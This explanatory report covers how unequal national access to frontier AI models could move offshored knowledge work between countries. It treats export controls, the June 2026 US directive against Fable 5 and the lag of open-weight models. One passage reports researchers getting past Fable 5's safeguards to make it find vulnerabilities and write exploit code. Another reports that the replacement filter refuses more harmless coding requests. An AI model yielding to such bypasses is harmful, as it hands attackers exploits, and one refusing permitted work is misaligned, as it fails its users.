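# Unequal national access to frontier AI and where knowledge work is done

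## What is unequal access to frontier AI, and why might it move work between countries?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given time. In 2026 they include the largest systems behind Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. A few companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate that the two countries account for about ninety per cent of the computing power behind such systems. Few other countries can hope to join them, because the cost of staying at the leading edge grows by a factor of two to three and a half every year.

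Firms everywhere else buy access from abroad, and in 2026 being able to pay was no longer enough to guarantee it. In June the US government ordered one developer to suspend access to its two newest models for all foreign nationals (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It lifted the order within three weeks. Restrictions like this could affect employment because a good deal of professional work is already sold across borders. If firms in one country can use a much better model than their competitors in another, customers may have a reason to move their contracts.

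### How a firm reaches a model

An AI model learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model's output is good. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This computing power is called "compute". Using the finished model also takes compute. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and developers usually charge business customers by the token.

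Token bills grow quickly with AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI that can make plans, carry out tasks with many uncertain steps and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An agent is usually a model joined to software that gives it a memory, a web browser and access to files. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) distinguish autonomous AI, which can do a worker's job alone, from non-autonomous AI, which only advises a person who still does the job. They treat the two as extremes and expect real workplaces to fall between them.

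A firm in Manila or Warsaw can use a frontier model through an app, through an application programming interface (API) that lets the firm's own software send requests to the model, or through a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing. When Anthropic put its Fable 5 model back on sale in July 2026, ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reported that the company's own platforms came first, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. In each case the model's weights stay on the provider's machines, so the provider can refuse further requests.

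Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough compute can download and run them, and no foreign government can switch off a copy that somebody already holds. The best-known recent ones come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than any single AI chip holds. A firm that wants independence from foreign providers therefore needs a cluster of chips and the engineers to run it, or a local company that will host the model.

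### Work that crosses borders

Knowledge work, such as software development, accounting, legal drafting, design and customer support, is work whose product is information or judgement. A US insurer that has its claims processed in Manila is offshoring, which means having work done in another country. If it pays a Philippine company to process them, it is also outsourcing, which means buying work from another firm, at home or abroad. If it opens its own Manila office instead, that office is a global capability centre, and the work is offshored but not outsourced. Moving the processing back to the United States would be reshoring, whether people or software did it.

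IESE Business School's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* (2026) dates the division of knowledge work between countries to the 1980s and 1990s, when advanced economies came to specialise in complex problem-solving and emerging economies in routine knowledge tasks. The standard example is call centres in India and the Philippines.

Economists explain the split by comparative advantage. As an invented example, suppose an American employee can settle ten routine claims or price five complicated policies in an hour, while an employee in Manila can settle eight claims or price one policy. The American is faster at both, but gives up two claims for each policy priced, while the employee in Manila gives up eight. A country has a comparative advantage in the work for which it gives up the least other work, so the Philippines has one in claims and the United States has one in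 pricing. If the insurer moves one American hour from claims to pricing and two Manila hours from pricing to claims, it gets three more policies priced and six more claims settled in the same three hours.

With wages of $30 an hour in Ohio and $6 in Manila, settling a claim costs $3.00 in Ohio and 75 cents in Manila. Cheng (2025), in *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies*, calls the use of such wage gaps labour arbitrage and considers it perhaps the strongest single driver of export-led development.

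### Three ways access can be unequal

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) sorts differences in access to AI agents into availability, quality and quantity. It is mainly about people and organisations, but adds that similar dynamics extend to competition between states.

Availability depends on whether an agent is sold in a place, whether the law permits its use, and whether the infrastructure exists to run it. It also depends on whether people can actually use the agent, given its price, its languages and their own skills. Price is the easiest of these to measure. *Artificial Intelligence for the few*, from the newsletter aigovernanceforall, applies a United Nations rule of thumb for broadband, under which a service is affordable if it costs at most 2% of national income per person. A $20 monthly subscription comes to $240 a year, so a country passes the test only if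 its income per person is at least $12,000. India and the Philippines, the two classic offshoring destinations, fall well short. The test suits households and freelancers better than outsourcing companies, though. An employer paying a Manila clerk $6 an hour spends close to $1,000 a month on wages, so another $20 is a minor cost if the tool works well.

Quality includes reasoning ability, speed, reliability and the ability to use outside tools and databases. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and tool use to matter most for inequality. In the claims office, for example, an agent that understands a claim perfectly but cannot open the insurer's records can only give advice. Sharp and colleagues also raise the possibility that governments will have developers sell "export versions" with weaker planning or more limited autonomy than the domestic product.

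Quantity is the number of agents a user can run at once. More agents can try several approaches in parallel, and many weaker agents sometimes outperform one stronger agent, although the gain shrinks fast when the agents are all alike. A shortage of compute would lead to differences between countries in how many agents users can run. Anton Leicht's essay *Beware the Permanent Periphery* describes a potential shortage of tokens as one reason for American developers to serve American buyers first.

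Governments and developers can combine these differences into three broad access regimes. Under open access, firms in every country may buy the best models. Under tiered access, some countries get them later, in a weaker form or smaller amounts. Under a cut-off, some countries can't get them at all. How much a country loses from restricted access depends on the frontier premium, which is the gap in usefulness between the best models and the best ones that are cheap or freely available.

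### From a missing model to a lost contract

The argument that unequal access to frontier AI moves work between countries has four steps: access differs by country, the difference changes what workers and firms can produce, buyers notice and move contracts, and governments react. Each step after the first depends on the one before it, and each could be wrong for different reasons.

It is uncertain whether access will stay unequal. Besides scarce tokens, Leicht names two pressures towards restriction: fear of misuse and fear of distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Open-weight models tend to make access more equal. Casper and colleagues put them 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability, and if users can tolerate that lag, a ban on the best models deprives them of little. The effect of a restriction also depends on its wording. A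 rule that only stopped sales to Philippine companies might still let Manila staff use the model through the American insurer's account. The June 2026 order closed that route because it applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, which would have included a Filipino clerk working in Ohio.

The argument about output is the most likely to depend on the job. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that firms in a country without advanced models lose productivity relative to competitors with uninterrupted access. That holds only where the better model does the work noticeably better, and last year's model may read a routine claim form well enough. Leicht argues that competitive fields have no fixed standard of "good enough", because the standard depends on the opponent's AI. Both points can apply to the same claims office, since fraudsters with stronger models make fraud harder to detect without making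 routine claims harder to process.

A country's gains from AI also depend on more than access. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses the International Monetary Fund's model of the world economy and makes AI's effect on a country depend on three things: how exposed its industries are, how prepared it is to absorb the technology, and whether it can get the necessary data and technology. Daniel Björkegren (2026), in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, stresses the other things AI needs to be useful, such as digital records, reliable electricity and experienced staff. He reports that skilled knowledge workers hold fewer than 10% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, against 41% in high-income ones. A country without enough records, electricity or experienced staff would gain little from open access and lose little if it were cut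 off. The Manila claims industry would have more to gain or lose, because it already has the staff and works from its clients' records.

Buyers may see the difference and still not switch suppliers. In the example above, the American clerk costs four times as much per claim, so an assistant available only in the United States would have to quadruple that clerk's output to make the costs equal. Contracts also run for years, and a new supplier has to learn the insurer's rules. Large suppliers, however, can move the work themselves. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services, the Indian outsourcing company, will give Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries. Under the same contract, a company that operates in so many countries could move work from an office that had lost access to one in another country that had kept it.

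Governments' reactions can affect every earlier step in the chain. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), published by the German broadcaster DW, reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" during the June suspension. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, developers in China and Japan promptly advertised models free of American export controls. Woodward and Rogoyski write that "coercion invites exit", and enough exit from American models would narrow the gap in access that started the chain. Leicht fears that governments will instead force domestic firms onto inferior local models for the sake of independence, adding to their disadvantage. A government might also do very little, because job losses that arrive slowly are easy to attribute to other causes, especially AI in general.

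### Replacement and relocation

People often confuse two effects. AI can replace offshored work everywhere, whoever has access to it, while unequal access can move work from a country without the best models to one that has them.

Cheng expects AI systems run by companies in rich countries to replace workers in call centres, data entry and claims processing, and cites a forecast that India will lose perhaps half a million outsourcing jobs within three years. This could happen even if nobody denied India access to the models. Leicht similarly argues that AI can disrupt a country by reaching its rivals, even if the country itself never gets it.

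Suppose an insurer uses an autonomous agent that can process a claim for 20 cents' worth of tokens, and a person then checks its work at sixty claims an hour. Checking costs 50 cents a claim in Ohio and 10 cents in Manila.

| Who has the agent | Cost per claim, Ohio | Cost per claim, Manila | Cheaper place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $3.00 | $0.75 | Manila |
| Both | $0.70 | $0.30 | Manila |
| Only US firms | $0.70 | $0.75 | Ohio |

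With equal access, Manila keeps the contract, but its office shrinks from 1,000 clerks to about 133 checkers because AI replaces the other 867 jobs. Under a cut-off, the remaining 133 jobs also leave Manila, and a similar number appear in Ohio. Only those 133 jobs relocate, but without them the Philippine company has no business left. This result depends on the invented prices. If the agent's tokens cost 30 cents a claim, Ohio's price would rise to 80 cents and the work would stay in Manila even under a cut-off.

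The table also shows why reshoring alone is poor evidence of unequal access. Before the agent existed, sending a claim to Manila saved $2.25. When both sides can use the agent, it saves 40 cents. If supervising a distant supplier costs the insurer more than that, the work will return to the United States even if nobody has restricted access. Measuring the effect of access requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if both places could buy the same model. Comparing two offshoring cities with similar wages and work, only one of which lost access, would come close to this. If both lost contracts at the same rate, replacement would be the more likely explanation. If contracts moved from the city that lost access to the other, unequal access would be the first explanation to consider, even if no jobs returned to the United States.

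## Who has had access to which models, and who decides?

Comparing two cities in this way requires one that lost access to the best models and a similar one that kept it, and the record up to December 2026 contains almost no such pairs. The US order of June 2026, the widest restriction so far, ended up shutting out everyone, including American customers. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to selected organisations for only the first thirteen days. The main exception is Anthropic's Mythos models, which the company has limited to chosen users since April.

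Firms in most countries have therefore been able to buy nearly every model on general sale in the United States. Developers used to decide alone whether to take that access away, but in 2026 the US Commerce Department and the White House began taking part in those decisions.

### Developers' own lists

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries and territories where they sell their services. Both lists leave out China and Russia but include India, the Philippines and Poland, so firms in some of the best-known offshoring destinations have had access to the same catalogue as American firms. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API requests from unlisted countries, after some developers in China had found ways to use the API.

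Companies can easily get around restrictions based on location. A Chinese company, for example, can open a subsidiary in Singapore and buy access from there. In September 2025 Anthropic closed this route by barring any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by owners from regions it does not support, such as China, wherever the company operates. Under this policy, a claims processor in Manila with a Chinese majority owner would lose access to Claude, while a Filipino-owned competitor in the same city would keep it.

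### Chips first, then model weights

US export controls on AI began with chips in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers them, added an ownership test in November 2023. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The test applies wherever the company operates, so a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia counts as Chinese. Some exporters evidently doubted that the requirement still applied, because BIS confirmed it in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

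The most ambitious attempt to sort countries was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licences worldwide for advanced chips and, for the first time, for the weights of certain closed models. *AI race heats up*, by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, describes three tiers. Close allies such as Australia, the United Kingdom and Taiwan had broad access, a large middle tier that included India, Singapore and Malaysia faced quotas and other restrictions, and the third tier faced an effective ban.

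According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the control on weights exempted open-weight models and any closed model trained with less computing power than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model. As open-weight models improved, more closed models would have become exempt.

Even if it had been in force, the rule would probably not have stopped a firm in Bangalore from using an American model through an API. BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over the internet is not an export. It took a similar view of software on an American server, as long as the foreign user could not download it and received no code. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

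In May 2025, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so the rule's three tiers never determined what anyone could buy. BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026, including the category for model weights.

### Mythos Preview and the first approved users

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company judged it too dangerous for general release and instead gave it to selected partners through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic later extended the programme to fifteen partner countries. OpenAI ran a comparable programme, Daybreak. At this stage each developer chose its own partners.

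By early May the White House was considering an executive order on new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). President Trump signed one on 2 June. It required officials to develop a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, and included a clause that nothing in the relevant section authorised a mandatory licence for releasing them. Ten days later the Commerce Department took a frontier model off the market.

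### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

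The part about foreigners inside the country is based on an old concept in US export law called a deemed export. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague with Indian citizenship, the law treats this as an export to India. The ordinary rule exempts permanent residents of the United States, but Anthropic's description of the June order does not include this exemption. The Diffusion Rule had also exempted some companies' permanent employees from its control on weights.

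Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) identifies the order as the first known use of US export powers against a particular frontier model. The law firm warned its clients that indirect use could count too. For example, a foreign employee who never logged in to Claude might still reach Fable 5 through a sales platform or coding tool that sent requests to it in the background.

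Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An account normally shows an email address and a means of payment. A single API customer may have thousands of people behind it, and an American company may employ foreigners in any office. That evening, the programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and it got its first error at 9:59 p.m., a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed on, and customers used them instead.

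The letter gave no details of the security concern. The administration said publicly that it feared hostile actors could get past the safeguards, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

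Anthropic complied and objected on the same day. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, and that the flaws involved were minor ones that other public models could also find. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such techniques, so recalling models on these grounds would halt new releases across the industry. The company did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted them to do so under a statute, through a transparent process based on technical facts.

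After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in these results because it wanted its product back on sale, and the government may have had other worries that it did not share. If the results are right, the order kept very little from foreign attackers, since Kimi K2.7 is Chinese and no American directive can withdraw it.

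The order is also hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier view of hosted software. A customer in Manila who sends a request to Fable 5 downloads nothing and never sees the code, but Commerce appears to have treated the request as an export. If that interpretation stands, Commerce could do the same for any American model on any American server, a much broader power than the Diffusion Rule would have given it.

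Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. For five days, selected American organisations had a frontier model while foreign partners waited. This was the clearest national gap in access during the episode, but it was far too short for contracts to move between countries.

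Under the settlement, Anthropic trained a new filter for all users that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests during routine coding. The company also promised government evaluators computing power for their tests and early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two weeks had gone into ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

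### From one order to a system of approvals

While Fable 5 was still off, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the government's first such request before a launch.

The GPT-5.6 preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. The government had approved their participation, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The difference matters because approval implies that the government could have refused. OpenAI added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", since it kept the best tools from users,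 cyber defenders and "global partners who need them". Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the general release on 9 July, which ended the limit.

The practice of choosing recipients continued after it lapsed. In mid-July CNBC reported that Anthropic's Glasswing list and OpenAI's Daybreak list now needed government approval under a new programme, Gold Eagle. CNBC cited two unnamed people, and the White House replied that participation is voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

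In early August the administration reviewed its framework with the main developers and decided not to publish it. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), outsiders could not learn which models the framework covers, what its thresholds are, or which "trusted partners" get early access. A foreign outsourcing company therefore cannot find out whether it could qualify.

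Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps amount to a licence requirement in practice. He effectively concedes that no law compels a developer to wait for permission, but says every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. Bove's reporting offers some support, citing a Politico account that officials had asked Anthropic to pull Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. On the other side, the administration cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks, and OpenAI described its cooperation as the quickest route to a broad release. It remains unclear from this evidence what would happen to a developer that refused.

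Developers have meanwhile kept their own limits on access. Anthropic uses verification programmes to control access to Mythos 5.2, which it introduced in November. On 30 November, Amodei announced in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause applies equally to all countries, but if Anthropic supplies approved organisations in the meantime, access to its newest models will depend on approval.

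### The November 2026 rule on chips and remote computing

Under the chip controls, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy advanced American chips but could rent them by the hour in someone else's data centre. On 16 November BIS announced a rule to close this gap, and it took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, an unusual arrangement for an export rule.

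Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's arithmetic speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres linked to work as one count together.

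CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes a passage of the rule that gives the training of advanced models as the main concern. But 760 chips are a small fraction of the tens of thousands used to train a frontier model, and are enough to hold about twenty copies of Kimi K3's weights. The threshold can therefore also apply to a Chinese company that rents chips abroad to serve a trained model to customers there. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

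The second part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to five countries that are not under an embargo: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The government sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), these reports are monthly, and Commerce threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

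An office in Kuala Lumpur can still use Claude or ChatGPT through an API. But if a Malaysian outsourcing company wants to host an open-weight model as protection against a repeat of what happened in June, the new chips for it now depend on an American licence. An American multinational with a capability centre in the same city can bring in chips under the exemption. If licences come slowly, the rule will give foreign-owned offices an advantage over local suppliers without moving any work out of the country.

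BIS has also loosened some location-based controls. In January 2026 it adopted a policy of considering sales of certain chips to China case by case, and in July it eased controls for the United Arab Emirates. A country's position under these rules can change within months, which is awkward for a buyer signing a multi-year outsourcing contract.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the state's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that 23 of them concern AI. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

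The draft would change little for ordinary customers abroad. It controls the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites and apps. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers is also exempt, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (Reuters, published by AsiaOne, 2026). A Manila firm that already has a copy of Kimi K3 could keep running it. Future open-weight releases are less certain, because the ministry promised "simplified licensing" for exports of open-source technology, which means exporters would still need a licence.

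The commerce ministry described the draft as routine management of technology trade, aimed at no particular country (Yicai Global, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, 2026). It also said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. In July, Reuters had reported that officials were discussing stricter measures with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, including limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. The October draft does not go that far. Public comment closed on 15 November, and exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft was published. Washington and Beijing had set up a dialogue on advanced AI only a month before the draft appeared.

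### What each limit depends on

Access limits can depend on where the user is, a person's nationality, who owns the company, or whether the organisation has approval. Some rules combine these criteria.

| Limit | Depends on | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' lists of supported countries | Location | In force |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Mainly location | Announced January 2025, never enforced, formally removed November 2026 |
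| Chip licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Location, with an exemption by ownership | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| China's draft export catalogue | Location of deployment and type of technology | Draft; some registration already required |
| Commerce directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nationality | Lifted 30 June 2026 |
| Anthropic's bar on majority-Chinese-owned firms | Ownership | In force since September 2025 |
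| Chip sales to companies based in embargoed countries | Ownership | In force since November 2023 |
| Remote computing for the same companies | Ownership | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Approval of the organisation | Ended 9 July 2026 |
| Verification for Mythos 5.2 | Approval of the user | In force |
| White House selection of early recipients | Approval of the organisation | Reported since July 2026; terms unpublished |

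A claims office in Manila has access under the developers' lists, and the ownership tests affect it only if its parent is Chinese. A nationality test, however, shuts out all of its Filipino staff, wherever they work. This is the strictest of the limits and the only one that has lapsed without leaving a general rule behind. But Commerce has shown that it can issue such an order in an afternoon, and developers have had time since June to build the nationality checks that Anthropic lacked. With those checks in place, a second directive could cut off everyone except American staff.

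Approval is harder to classify because an approved list need not mention countries. It still makes access unequal between countries if officials clear domestic organisations first, as they did with Mythos 5 on 26 June. So far this has mattered mostly for cybersecurity, and a claims office loses little without a model built to find software flaws. It would lose more if a general-purpose model stayed limited to approved organisations for months, which could happen for the first time as a result of Anthropic's present pause.

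## How far behind is a country without the best models?

If a claims office in Manila lost the leading American models, it could still run an open-weight model itself or pay a company to host one. It would lose only the leading models' advantage in usefulness over these alternatives. Nobody has directly measured that advantage across all office work. Researchers instead estimate how many months open-weight models take to match the test scores of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Most estimates from 2026 fall between three and eight months.

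### The lag in months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch measured how far the best available open-weight model lagged behind closed models by finding the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. Because test scores depend partly on chance, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. The lag averaged four months by this generous standard, and six months when the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright.

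Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, had been on sale since 18 November 2025, so by the stricter standard Kimi was at least five months behind on its first day. The lag then grew daily until a better open-weight model appeared. The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

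CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026, using nine benchmarks, two of them private. According to Epoch, open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. Epoch accepts that its own estimate of the gap may therefore be too low.

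Other estimates are shorter. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the best open-weight models were six points behind the best closed one on a widely used index of general ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) converts scores on this index into months. In June, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a score that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But this method measures each open-weight model only on its release day, when the lag is shortest. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, while Anthropic's Fable 5, which was already out, scored 60.

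In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Fable 5, then 37 days old, and GPT-5.6 Sol, then 7 days old, at front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see) in tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). This suggested that the gap had closed, but Kimi K3 did much worse on other tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found it far behind the leading US models at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. CAISI, the American tester, cautioned that its cyber score for the model came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so it was less certain than its other scores.

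The lag depends on the ability measured. After testing GLM-5.3, Barry estimated a lag of six to seven months in cyber ability (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. These results are evidence against forecasts that the gap was about to close. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended a trend line to a lag of zero on that date, but warned that the line came from a single benchmark.

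### What a few months mean for useful work

The same lag in months puts more work out of a country's reach when AI is improving faster. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 estimates that AI "time horizons" in software engineering double about every four months. A time horizon is the length of task a model can usually complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. At that speed, a model four months behind can complete tasks half as long, and one eight months behind can complete tasks a quarter as long. If time horizons doubled once a year, a four-month lag would shorten the tasks by about a fifth.

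Tests by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, also suggest that open-weight models fall further behind on long tasks. On narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In AISI's cyber ranges, which are practice networks that take many steps to work through, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models, so the lag on its tests was shrinking. Office work done by agents also takes many steps, but no one has shown that the cyber result carries over to accounting or claims processing.

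Some differences between models may not show up in test scores. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argues that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores. He expects this to matter most for assistants to knowledge workers, because these workers keep bringing new problems. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues are more impressed by open models. Their paper, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), says that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Both views could be right if firms use open models for repetitive tasks and closed ones for unfamiliar problems.

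For easy tasks, a lag can exaggerate the loss. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1. Suppose one model is 400 points ahead of another:

- If the weaker model succeeds on 99% of routine claims, the stronger one succeeds on 99.9%.
- If the weaker model succeeds on 50% of complicated claims, the stronger one succeeds on 91%.
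- If the weaker model solves 5% of difficult fraud cases, the stronger one solves 34%.

The stronger model makes nine fewer mistakes per thousand of the office's routine claims, which may not justify a higher price. But it nearly doubles the number of complicated claims that staff can hand over to it. A country that sells mostly routine processing therefore loses less from using an old model than one that sells engineering.

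### What could widen or narrow the gap

Compute is the main advantage of the leading developers, but followers need less of it than pioneers do. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which is speculative, is about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 85 times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher on Epoch's index. Scarce compute evidently did not stop Moonshot from reaching an old frontier, though it may make reaching the current one harder.

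Part of the saving may come from distilling better models. The Decoder mentions distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness on the hardest exploits. Distillation requires access to the better model. If American developers manage to block that access, for instance with ownership rules like Anthropic's, Chinese open-weight models may fall further behind. An office in Manila that relied on those models would then have weaker models because of a restriction aimed at China.

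Developers can also stop publishing weights. Meta and Alibaba published the weights of earlier models, but Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, both from spring 2026, as available only through an API. Muse Spark scored 155.1, more than three points above Kimi K2.6. Lambert expects Chinese open-weight developers to face funding difficulties before their American rivals, possibly by the end of 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later. If he is right, the gap could widen in 2027 even without new export controls.

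For now, Chinese companies still release large open-weight models, and the low prices of these models also narrow the gap. Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and ranked above it in Arena's broader text comparison. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, described Chinese open-weight models as drastically cheaper than American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A firm on a fixed budget can spend the saving on more attempts at a task or more checking. Smaller models help firms that cannot afford a cluster of chips. Epoch found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less before.

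### How much do people use the open models?

The best-known evidence on model use comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models and publishes weekly totals. *One year of OpenRouter* (CodeSOTA, 2026) reports that Chinese model developers supplied 52% of the tokens among OpenRouter's nine largest vendors in April 2026, up from 15% a year before. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) also puts Chinese open models above half of usage, but says they were still a small fraction in March. The two accounts probably count different sets of models.

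A vendor's share of tokens can differ greatly from its share of spending because token prices vary. CodeSOTA notes that some vendors' tokens cost 10 to 30 times as much as others'. If the 48% of tokens not from Chinese vendors all cost ten times as much as the Chinese ones, Chinese vendors would receive only about 10% of the money.

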